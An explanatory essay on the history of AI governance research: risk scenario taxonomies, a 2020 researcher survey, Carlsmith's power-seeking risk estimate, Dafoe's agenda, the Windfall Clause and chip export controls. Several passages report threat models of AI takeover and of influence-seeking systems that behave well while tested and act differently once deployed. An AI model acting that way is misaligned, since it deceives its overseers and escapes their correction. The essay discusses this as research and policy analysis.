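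The two scenarios in the debate were both too loosely defined for anyone to say with confidence which was closer to the truth. The debate was also mainly about how likely a sudden takeoff was, so a policymaker who accepted either side's view would still have had to work out what to do.

### Taking the scenarios apart

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, went to a conference on beneficial AI in January 2019 and noticed how much the attendees' reasons for worrying about AI differed. He had previously thought of these reasons as facets of one idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six arguments, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the others. The Effective Altruism Forum lists the post under disentanglement research. The last column of the table below applies a question like Garfinkel's to Ngo's list.

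| Argument | What goes wrong | Would it be enough if AI did what its operators intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisers | An AI optimises hard for a goal that misstates human values, and quickly takes control | Probably |
| Target loading | People know the right goal but cannot make an AI pursue it | Yes |
| Prosaic alignment | Competition puts AIs in charge of the economy, and people can no longer understand or correct them | Partly, since AIs with different masters may still conflict |
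| Human safety | Nobody's values stay acceptable after absolute power over a very long time | No |
| Misuse and vulnerabilities | People use AI for weapons, repression or hacking, or trust it with projects too large to check | No |
| Large impacts | AI changes the world so much that influencing the change early is worthwhile | Unclear, because the argument names no particular failure |

Ngo was uneasy about finding so many arguments for one conclusion. If people in a field keep the conclusion while changing their reasons, they may be rationalizing. But he also described what a movement against nuclear weapons might have feared in the 1930s: deliberate use, accidents, a runaway chain reaction and political instability. Its members would have disagreed about the danger and been wrong about one of their fears, but they would have been right to worry. He concluded that AI safety researchers were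 "still confused about the very problem we are facing". He asked them to write more descriptions of how people might deploy advanced AI and what could then go wrong, and to state which problem each research agenda addressed.

Two such descriptions came out in 2019. The first was *Reframing Superintelligence*, an FHI technical report by Eric Drexler, whose views Garfinkel had mentioned alongside Hanson's and Yudkowsky's. Drexler (2019) argued that rapid self-improvement does not need a self-improving agent. If advances in AI gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, they will also speed up the parts of AI research that people still do, and the better AI that results will speed up that research further. This feedback loop runs through a whole industry of specialised tools, none of which has to rewrite itself or have goals of its own.

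Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. In his example, a translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task ends once it has produced the text, and it gains nothing by planning beyond that. Yudkowsky's scenario had combined fast progress with a single powerful agent. If either can occur without the other, a policymaker who expects fast progress doesn't have to plan for a lone machine that seizes control, but expecting slow progress isn't enough to rule out dangerous agents.

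Drexler thought a world of services would still be unsafe, because it could strengthen bad actors, supply addictive or disruptive products, and make dangerous agents easier to build. But he thought developers would have little reason to build such agents, because services could do the same work. This is the weakest step in the argument, because someone who wants to make money has a strong reason to want an agent that can earn it by any available means with little supervision. The model is also partly a recommendation for developing AI safely, so whether it comes true depends on whether developers follow it.

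The other account was by Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on training AI from human feedback. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells two stories in which AI spreads widely through the economy before any disaster. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime, which is easier to measure than actual crime, and eventually do it by suppressing complaints. Companies raise profits by manipulating their customers. People notice and fix some of these failures, until the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to correct. People actually get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

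The second story is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well because good scores help it gain influence. Testing for good behaviour can make this worse by rewarding systems for seeming well-behaved. These systems stay useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock leaves people unable to recover from many of them failing at once. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but thought it "very plausible" that training would produce them by default.

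Christiano separated the cause of a catastrophe from its speed. Garfinkel's two extremes differ in how suddenly AI improves. Christiano thought the underlying problems were much the same in both cases, although with very fast progress they would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world. His first story is also relevant to Garfinkel's question about near-term and long-term problems. It begins with corporate lobbying and misleading statistics and gradually gets worse, so anyone who takes it seriously has to study the earlier and later dangers together.

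### What researchers believed in 2020

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers which of several scenarios they found most likely. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, at organisations that included FHI, CSET, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each scenario was to be the explanation. The answers therefore show how likely respondents thought the scenarios were relative to each other, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

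| Scenario | Median probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world | 10% to 12.5% |
| Influence-seeking AIs fail together (Christiano's second story) | 10% to 12.5% |
| AIs pursue easily measured goals (his first story) | 10% to 12.5% |
| A war made worse by AI | 10% to 12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse outside such a war | 10% to 12.5% |
| Something else | 20% |

Individual respondents had much stronger views than the medians reflect. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. For the scenario with a lone hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 20%.

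Clarke and colleagues also reported that answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. For comparison, they considered what would happen if respondents had divided into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. A sixth of them would have answered 100% for any given scenario and the rest 0%, so the mean would be 16.7% and the average distance from it about 28 points. The actual disagreement was therefore between a third and two-thirds as large as total polarisation would have produced. Yet the respondents weren't sure of their answers, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about fair dice).

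"Something else" had the highest median probability, and most of the scenarios that respondents described under it had never appeared in public. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the lone hostile AI. Clarke and colleagues warned that these respondents had not necessarily found fault with that scenario and might only have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first. They also acknowledged flaws in the survey's design and published only a shortened version of the results. Even so, the survey is good evidence that three years after Flynn's post, the field had more scenarios than before and had not agreed on which ones mattered most.

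### Carlsmith's multiplication

The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. The field had also given these scenarios most of its attention, but in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel wanted even their arguments "much more sussed out" before he would tell people to leave other valuable careers for one in AI risk.

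Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to supply this. He belonged to a team set up to examine the beliefs behind the funder's priorities, which it summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Carlsmith later recalled in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the team wanted the reasoning laid out so that a reader who did not trust its staff could follow it and say where it went wrong. In April 2021 he made public *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in which he cites Garfinkel's interview and thanks him for comments.

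Carlsmith's report deals with AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith broke the danger from such systems before 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
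|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power against human wishes are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
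| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product matches the report's figure of about 5%. It is proportional to the probability of each premise, so doubling the third to 80% gives 10.3%, and setting the first to 100% gives 7.9%. Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises and got results from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and the range is a better guide to what he knew than the 5%.

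In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Even if he had become certain of the first two, the product of all six would have risen only to 9.9%. He had therefore probably raised his probability for at least one of the other four, unless he had given more weight to catastrophes that bypass the premises, for which he had originally added a percentage point or two. In November 2025 Carlsmith put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits. That is a wider question with no 2070 deadline, so the figure doesn't show how his answer to the original question had changed.

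He knew that multiplying probabilities can mislead. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. They also find it hard to fully imagine, when judging a later premise, that the earlier ones have already come true. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He admitted that this was weak reassurance because he was by then used to thinking in six steps.

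*Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk* objected to the direction of the argument. The premises list what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could equally list what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. With invented numbers, if safety takes five achievements and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of reaching it is 33%. Both lists can be consistent with the same facts, but someone who hesitates to give any item a probability above 80% will be optimistic using the first list and pessimistic using the second.

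Carlsmith's premises are more useful as a list of places where a policy could act. For example, Flynn thought nobody could yet advise on strict liability for AI accidents. Carlsmith lists liability as something that could make companies less willing to deploy systems they are unsure about, which would lower the probability of his third premise. If liability lowered it from 40% to 30%, his overall estimate of the risk would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%. Nobody knows whether the effect would be that large, but a lawyer or an economist can study how liability changes a company's decision to release a product. That is a much better question than whether strict liability is good for the transition to advanced AI, and finding such questions is the kind of progress Flynn hoped for.

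### Can anyone complete Garfinkel's sentence?

The value of some policies depends on which scenario occurs. Research on making AI do what its operators intend helps against a lone hostile AI and against influence-seeking systems, but not against misuse, where the operator's intentions are the problem. A public body that investigated AI accidents would help in Christiano's second story if small failures came first. It would do less in his first story, which may contain no accident to investigate, and almost nothing if people could not recover from the first serious failure. Even when small failures do come first, Christiano noted, people who are good at stopping them may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into a larger response.

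Other policies would reduce the risk in some scenarios and increase it in others. Flynn had heard plausible arguments that greater corporate concentration might be good. On Ngo's list, the argument about competition supports that view, since a company with fewer rivals is under less pressure to deploy AI it doesn't understand. The argument about human safety counts against it, because concentration gives a few people more power for longer. The taxonomy shows why thoughtful people disagree about concentration, but anyone choosing a policy also needs to know which danger is greater, and the 2020 survey found researchers divided on that question.

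One reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* tried to derive priorities directly from its results by matching each scenario to a field of work, and calculated that alignment research was only about twice as important as work on cooperation. A co-author replied in the comments that fields and scenarios do not match one to one. Some kinds of cooperation would probably make both war and misaligned AI less likely, and it would be more useful to compare specific plans. The reader answered that broad comparisons take much less work. Both had a point, but the co-author's example also reduces the need for Garfinkel's taxonomy. If a policy helps in most scenarios, a government can adopt it without knowing which one is coming, and sorting scenarios matters most for the policies that Flynn found hardest to judge.

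In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and Goldstein classify the ways humanity might survive AI. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Each survival story requires one of these premises to fail. This classification is closer to what a policymaker needs than a list of disasters. A ban on advanced AI is an attempt to make the first premise false, while alignment research and the monitoring of AI systems are attempts to make the second false. A policymaker can ask supporters of a policy which story it belongs to and what else must happen for that story to come true.

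The list of disaster scenarios has kept growing. *Catastrophe through Chaos*, from January 2025, and *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, from March 2026, both link to *What failure looks like*. Christiano had warned that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. If he was right, it makes little sense to aim for a complete set of scenarios, and policymakers would do better with the few distinctions on which a policy's value depends.

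### Concepts and evidence

People may have learned more about the future of AI from real AI systems than from any of these writings. In 2008 Yudkowsky had little regard for scaling up simple neural networks, while Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered knowledge by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that modern deep learning took off when people ran old methods with far more computing power. That result counted against part of each man's view, and 700 pages of argument had not revealed it. Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he thought his abstract model still fitted quite well, though language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

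But the evidence has settled more about how developers build powerful AI than about what goals such AI will have or how quickly it might get out of control. On those two questions, conceptual work helped identify which observations would matter, which observation alone could not do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) listed narrower claims alongside Carlsmith's premises. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Others are that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve their goals.

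Researchers can look for signs of all three in existing models. The first would seem a curiosity to someone who had not read an argument like Christiano's. He explains that it is dangerous because a system that seeks influence and can tell when people are testing it has a reason to behave well until the tests end.

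## The 2018 research agenda for AI governance and its successors

Sorting scenarios was part of the larger job of writing down what the whole field needed to know. Flynn had told readers of *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* to expect a broad research agenda from FHI. It came out in August 2018 as *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), which set out nine areas of research in 53 pages. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed GovAI, had finished a first draft in July 2017, two months before Flynn's post.

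In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe described the agenda, which he was still working on, as a document that "systematizes the questions". His group then had almost a dozen people. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, he said the field was "in its infancy".

### Three clusters instead of four

Dafoe defined AI governance in almost the same words that Flynn had used for AI strategy research. He counted AI as transformative if it led to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He did not require change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, partly because the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

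Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda divided the field into three clusters. The technical landscape covers what AI may become able to do, how fast it is improving and what it takes to make it safe. AI politics covers how governments, companies, researchers and the public will compete and cooperate over AI. Ideal governance covers what these groups would build if they could cooperate well enough.

The draft Flynn quoted had a fourth cluster, for "crafting the actual policies to be implemented". The abstract for *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford University's CISAC, seems to date from between the two versions and has three clusters, the last still called AI governance. By August 2018, "AI governance" was the name of the whole field. Dafoe kept his analogy of building a city, but it now ended at the master plan. The published agenda no longer had the policy cluster, so it had no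 separate place for research on policy mechanisms, the same gap Leung had found in Flynn's terms.

The other clusters still included some policy. Under international security, Dafoe described four possible international bodies, from weakest to strongest. The first would set safety standards, the second would also rule on violations and authorise sanctions, the third could enforce compliance itself, and the fourth would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology. He thought the first was "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". He also wrote that government and company leaders were already asking for guidance, which is hard to reconcile with Flynn's advice to hold back.

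### Which questions were ready

Dafoe included a test that helps answer this. He thought a question was more likely to be tractable if a researcher could describe a well-defined way to answer it, study it in isolation, or reduce it to checkable facts. The table applies this test to his nine areas and lists the question in each that comes closest to passing and the one that seems furthest from passing.

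| Area | Closest to ready | Furthest from ready |
|---|---|---|
| Technical possibilities | Can cryptography let countries monitor an agreement without exposing secrets? | Will AI that gives wise advice arrive before AI that can win a cyberwar with one strike? |
| Measuring and forecasting progress | How does performance grow with computing power, data and training time? | Which capabilities matter most strategically? |
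| AI safety | Can developers separate a system's goals from its abilities, so that outsiders can judge the goals? | How much safety does extra money, talent or testing time buy? |
| Domestic politics | How do people react when automation threatens their jobs? | Could AI surveillance strengthen democracy? |
| International political economy | Do companies patent AI innovations or keep them secret? | How would an economic race between countries unfold? |
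| International security | What legal tools could a state use to control AI companies? | Could one country stabilise the world alone without risking catastrophe? |
| Values and principles | What do publics, researchers and governments want from AI? | Which principles prevent large mistakes while people are still learning what they value? |
| Institutions and mechanisms | None | What is the least intrusive way to prevent new extreme risks? |
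| Positive visions | None | What simple vision would persuade rivals to cooperate? |

By this rough sorting, seven of the nine areas had at least one question that a specialist could have started on in 2018, though AI safety is a borderline case. The other two are both in ideal governance, which Dafoe called the least developed cluster. This supports the reviewers who had told Flynn that plenty of well-defined questions were still unanswered.

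But most of the questions that were ready to be studied had been ready before Dafoe wrote them down. On automation, for example, he could already cite an analysis of surveys from 17 European countries, which found that people with more automatable jobs were more supportive of redistribution. His contribution there was to explain why such findings might matter for far more powerful AI.

Dafoe also disentangled views about how hard it is to make AI safe. One view is that safety is easy and adds perhaps 1% to 10% to the cost of developing a system. Others are that it adds 10% to 100%, or more than 100%. People who choose the middle range may still disagree about incentives. Some think companies already have good reasons to be careful, and others think they will have them after a few accidents. Dafoe pointed out that this second group assumes recoverable accidents will come before any unrecoverable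 ones. Others expect humanity to muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons, and the most pessimistic expect competition and overconfidence to prevent the necessary patience.

These views lead to different policies. If safety requires little sacrifice and a small lead over rivals brings little advantage, the world may manage without radical new institutions. If safety requires a large sacrifice and a small lead brings a large advantage, it may need them. People who disagree about regulation can use these conditions to check whether their underlying disagreement is about engineering. Dafoe did not choose among the options, the last of which was "We don't know".

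Dafoe did not rank his questions, and said this was deliberate. His simplest advice to researchers was to begin with the questions that "most grab you". He thought there was a vast range of work to do and that people should specialise according to their strengths and interests. A newcomer, he thought, might need several months to get up to speed. This differs greatly from Flynn's picture of a field in need of a few gifted people. It also means the agenda could occupy many researchers without providing the strategic direction Flynn wanted from them.

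### From inequality to the Windfall Clause

One of Dafoe's broadest questions was what governments and companies could do about inequality. He expected AI to increase it, because digital products cost little to copy and so tend to favour a single winner, and because income would shift from workers to the owners of capital. In the section on ideal governance, he hinted that people might be able to agree now to share future wealth, since they care less about distant money, value each extra dollar less as they grow richer, and don't yet know who will win. He credited this argument to a paper he had written with Bostrom and Flynn.

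In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned the hint into a proposal. Their co-authors were Dafoe, Garfinkel, Leung and Flynn. Less than two and a half years earlier, Flynn had urged people to postpone concrete policy. The basic idea was older than the agenda. A reader commenting on *FHI Report*, the forum post that announced the proposal, traced it to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

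A company that signs the clause makes a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues used profits of 1% of the world's annual output as a rough threshold for a windfall. Their brackets below are illustrative. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket.

| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share to donate | Companies at that level by 2020 |
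|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | All but one, including Apple at about 0.06% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | Saudi Aramco, the state oil company |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | None that the authors could find in history |
| Over 10% | 50% | None |

In one example, a company earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profits.

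O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that money from the clause could act as insurance for people whom AI had made unemployable. Spread evenly, $488 billion would give ten billion people about $49 each, or the poorest 100 million about $4,900 each. The clause could therefore help a great deal as targeted aid, but a government could not rely on it to replace lost earnings across a whole economy. O'Keefe and colleagues left open whether to divide the money equally among countries, divide it equally among people, or give more to poorer countries.

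The design avoids much of the uncertainty that had made Flynn cautious. Nobody needs to know which AI scenario is coming, because a company makes large payments only if its profits grow enormously. The small payments in the second bracket are meant to give the company and the recipients practice before any large ones are due, and to make it harder for the company to deny later that it meant the promise.

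### Would a company sign, and should it?

Directors have to act in their company's interest, so O'Keefe and colleagues needed to show that directors could legally make such a promise. They concentrated on Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Its courts generally defer to directors' judgement and allow reasonable gifts. As a guide to what is reasonable, they use the federal limit on tax-deductible donations, which is 10% of taxable income. A windfall payment could exceed that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should consider the clause's expected cost at signing rather than the eventual payment. They compared the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. He later made over $5.3 billion from them before tax, but the award was probably reasonable when the company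 made it.

A company's promise to donate part of a future windfall can have quite a small expected cost. One commenter on *FHI Report* put it at about $650 million today for a promise to donate 10% of a huge profit in 2060, if the chance of earning that profit is 1%. The cost rises in proportion to the chance, so at 10% it would be $6.5 billion. The promise is therefore cheapest while a windfall still looks unlikely, which is a reason to ask companies for it without waiting for strategic clarity.

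A commenter called Larks objected that the clause would discourage investment and so make everyone poorer in the long run. An investment that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% donation. However, the 50% rate applies only to a company whose profits exceed a tenth of world output. With a 20% donation, the return would be 11%. Cullen O'Keefe, the report's lead author, conceded in the comments under *FHI Report* that the clause would reduce innovation to some extent and that the report had not dealt adequately with the economic literature. He still thought the clause's benefits probably outweighed the loss of innovation.

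Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed, which would put the more public-spirited ones at a disadvantage. Exempting shares issued after signing could solve this, but a commenter who had worked as an equity analyst described how founders could exploit the exemption. They could sign early, sell exempt shares until the original shares made up about 1% of the company, and then buy the original shares back. O'Keefe preferred that the company create shares of low initial value when it signs and put them in a trust.

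Unlike "what should be done about inequality?", these are questions that an economist or a lawyer can work on. At least on this subject, research had reached the stage of a concrete recommendation in Flynn's sequence, but no company is known to have adopted the clause.

OpenAI had adopted something similar before the report came out. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to the nonprofit that controlled it. It has since replaced that cap with ordinary shares. After the change, in October 2025, the nonprofit held shares worth about $130 billion and was due to receive more if the company reached a certain valuation, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). This resembles a variant O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested, in which a company gives shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value pass a threshold. OpenAI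 had helped to fund their research, and O'Keefe had an OpenAI email address when the report came out. Their proposal may have influenced the new arrangement, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

In October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). At a valuation of close to $1 trillion, those shares would be worth nearly $50 billion. Under the clause's illustrative brackets, the company would owe nothing yet, because payments begin only when annual profits exceed $100 billion. Anthropic's pledge is more generous in the near term, but the percentage it gives would not rise automatically with profits, as it would under the clause. The fund also sits within the company. O'Keefe and colleagues had wanted outsiders to have a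 say in how the money was spent, and Pollard and Grantham-Philips found that the companies had not settled who would choose the beneficiaries.

### Dafoe's defence of the research

In an essay published later in 2020, Dafoe argued that judging research only by whether somebody adopts its proposals leaves out most of its value. The Windfall Clause has achieved little by that standard. Dafoe contrasted a product model of research, in which a decision-maker uses the finished paper, with a field-building model, in which people gain expertise, contacts and credibility by working on a problem and can then advise on decisions that nobody foresaw when the work began.

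Dafoe's agenda fits this account fairly well. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course for people new to the field, assigned the agenda's sections on international security and ideal governance in its fourth week. The Windfall Clause also gave its authors and critics practice in corporate law and finance, which are useful for other questions about AI companies.

This defence could be made of almost any research, because almost any research teaches something to the people who do it. To show that this research was a good use of time, we would have to compare the researchers with similar people who had spent the same years in a ministry, a law firm or an AI company. klevanoff and others had argued in 2017 that people would learn more from practical policy work. Dafoe's model does not refute them, because practical work also builds expertise and contacts. But under his model, Flynn's second claim could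 be true even if the big strategic questions stayed unanswered, because research could open up policy work by preparing people for it.

### Ordering the field again

Dafoe had arranged the field by subject, but in January 2022 Sam Clarke, who had co-written the survey of risk scenarios, arranged it by how close the work is to practice. His overview starts with strategy research, the search for good high-level goals, and tactics research, the search for plans to reach them. Policy development then turns the plans into specific measures, and advocacy and implementation follow. The first steps are close to Convergence Analysis's levels of research, and policy development fills the gap that Leung had noticed.

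*Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) still used the vocabulary of 2017, setting out to "disentangle and consolidate the field". Matthijs Maas had also compiled most of the reading list that Flynn recommended to newcomers. His literature review sorts existing work by what it contributes: an understanding of the problem, a list of who could act and how, or a specific proposal, such as licensing, pauses in AI development or new international institutions. The third category covers policy, which had no cluster of its own in Dafoe's agenda.

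Maas still found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. He wrote that most research so far had tried to reduce uncertainty about the basic features of the situation, such as how AI will develop, who will deploy it and when governments can usefully act. He estimated that he had captured at best about 70% of the work on many questions, partly because a good deal of it was unpublished. This may have been as much of an obstacle for newcomers as the difficulty of the questions, because people outside a few organisations could not easily find out what was already known.

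Neither Clarke nor Maas ranked the questions by urgency. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has since done so in a list of questions that can't be left for later. It expects AI to eventually do most strategy research, and argues that once the world has perhaps 100 times its present capacity for such work, an extra month of human work today will have added very little, unless somebody needed the result before then. It roughly guessed that this point was five years away, with a range of about 1.5 to 15 years.

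Flynn had wanted policy to wait for strategy research. Forethought would delay much of that research too, until AI can help with it. It therefore gives priority to questions about the early period, such as which effects of AI will come first, how power might become concentrated and which early choices will be hard to reverse. It would postpone most work on dividing up outer space, the welfare of AI systems and the control of extremely advanced AI, unless there is a particular reason to start now. If AI does become able to do this research, the shortage of gifted human researchers that Flynn described will end even if no one has learned how to train more of them.

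The calculation depends on how likely the help is to arrive. A commenter on the list imagined a project with a 50% chance that later work, more than 100 times as large, will make it needless, and a 50% chance that hardly any later work happens. If the project would be worth *V* without the later work, its expected value is now

0.5 × *V* + 0.5 × (at most 0.01 × *V*) ≈ 0.5 × *V*.

A 50% chance that AI will help with a late-stage project only halves the project's value. Projects often differ in value by more than a factor of two, so a late-stage project that would otherwise be three times as valuable as an early one is still 1.5 times as valuable. If the chance of help is 90%, the value falls to about a tenth, but the commenter thought one could rarely be that confident, because AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy, outside researchers might lack access to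 the best systems, or the answer might be needed earlier than expected.

The same reasoning applies to dividing a budget of hours between topics. Suppose the value of an extra hour on a topic is inversely proportional to the hours already spent on it. If two topics are equally important, but one is certain to need human work and the other has a 50% chance of needing it, they should get hours in a ratio of two to one. With 60 hours, the first topic would get 40 and the second 20.

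One of Forethought's authors accepted the arithmetic but disputed the probabilities. He argued that people living before the Industrial Revolution could have confidently predicted that the capacity for thinking about space would grow greatly before anyone reached the Moon. He also thought that work on a postponable topic should focus on futures in which AI help doesn't arrive, and that its value depends on how much influence people have in those futures. Another commenter noted that some preparations, such as building coalitions or systems to detect new diseases, take time no matter how much thinking AI can do. The Windfall Clause is similar, since better advice later cannot recreate the time when nobody knew who the winners would be.

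### New questions or the same ones?

Many of Forethought's questions would have been familiar to a reader of the 2018 agenda.

| Dafoe in 2018 | Forethought's list | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Will progress be sudden and broad, or gradual and uneven? | Which capabilities will come first, and how fast? | Forethought assumes some continuity and asks about the order |
| When might a state take control of AI research? | Should we expect states to interfere in the industry? | Very little |
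| How might AI help governments to repress people? | Which checks and balances will stop working, and how must they adapt? | The question is about particular safeguards |
| What would ideal global governance look like? | What medium-term position would make later success more likely? | The aim is more modest |

Three of the four questions are now easier to work on. A constitutional lawyer can examine which safeguards depend on human officials who might refuse an order, whereas the effect of AI on forms of government is a subject for a whole discipline. But the improved questions have not yet been answered, and Forethought explicitly rejects the idea that only implementation remains.

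Lists of open questions also make a field look more stagnant than it is, because researchers remove the ones they have answered. In 2018, Dafoe asked how far AI's performance improves with more computing power and data. By 2023, Maas referred to "scaling laws", which are measured relationships of this kind, and described a debate about whether scaling up existing methods would be enough to produce transformative AI. This is clear progress on one of the agenda's central questions, and most of it came from experiments by AI developers, who needed the answer to decide how large a model to train next.

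## Chip export controls: policy research that did not wait

In January 2019, five months after Dafoe's agenda came out, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET, then the largest centre in the United States devoted to AI and policy, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* (2019). CSET had the much more practical purpose of giving US officials technical analysis and advice while the big strategic questions were still open. Flynn, who had told most people to hold off on concrete policy, joined it as a research fellow.

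CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research organisation. He hired people from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and Helen Toner from Open Philanthropy. CSET planned to track technology in other countries, write briefings with practical options, and train people for government jobs. Two more grants in 2021 brought Open Philanthropy's total funding to about $102 million, and by July 2022 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

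Open Philanthropy, the funder, shared some of Flynn's worries. It admitted in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its page on the first grant, that the grant could easily be "premature", since the risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood. It also feared that CSET might attract regulation too early. But it expected demands for government action to become more frequent whatever it did, and it wanted officials to have good advice when they came. klevanoff had made much the same argument in 2017. Open Philanthropy also thought that security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more likely.

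### Where the leverage comes from

CSET's best-known work is on computer chips. Saif Khan, a researcher there, mapped the supply chain to find out which countries could make each input an advanced chip factory needs. Engineers label generations of chips by a transistor size in nanometres (nm), and chips with smaller numbers are faster, cheaper to run and harder to make. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 companies that could make chips at 180 nm or below, or planned to, but only three at 5 nm, then the most advanced size. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion to build, and equipment could account for 80% of that.

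Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, while China made about 2% of it. Supply was most concentrated in photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sold photolithography machines for chips at 90 nm and below, and only ASML made the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to mass-produce the best chips.

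Khan and Flynn drew a policy from this map in four steps:

1. AI, surveillance and many advanced weapons need enormous amounts of calculation, which is far more expensive on old chips.
2. China imports most of its chips, and the factories it is building to replace those imports depend on foreign machines.
3. If the three countries withhold the machines, China cannot build advanced factories and has to go on importing advanced chips.
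4. The exporting countries can then refuse chips to the Chinese military and surveillance agencies while selling them to everyone else.

In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) estimated how much the first step matters by comparing the cost of chips China could still make under different cutoffs with the cost of 5 nm chips. The table applies his ratios to a computation that would cost $10 million on 5 nm chips.

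| Countries withhold machines for | Cost using the best chips China could still make | Khan's judgement of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | $250 million | Moderately effective at first, since China already has many such factories |
| 28 nm and below | $130 million | Highly effective, at least in the near term |
| 16 nm and below | $50 million | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
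| 5 nm and below | Under $20 million | Long-lasting, but perhaps too weak to matter |

A broad cutoff hurts China the most, but it includes older machines that Chinese companies are closer to making themselves. Khan thought a cutoff at 28 or 16 nm would work for longer than one at 45 nm. He estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial extreme ultraviolet machines, if it ever did.

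Khan and Flynn's fourth step was for the exporting countries to keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial use, because a general ban would send Chinese customers to Chinese factories. Khan noted that private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Chinese state subsidies were about $15 billion a year. If that spending was $200 billion, moving a tenth of it to Chinese suppliers would bring them more than the subsidies did. He also warned that broad controls on chips could do "severe" and irreparable damage to the American industry, which relied on Chinese sales.

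Khan made two other recommendations that became important later. Countries should act together, because a Chinese customer refused by one supplier will look for another. They should also vet large purchases of cloud computing, since a Chinese company could otherwise rent chips it was not allowed to import.

### From the papers to the rules

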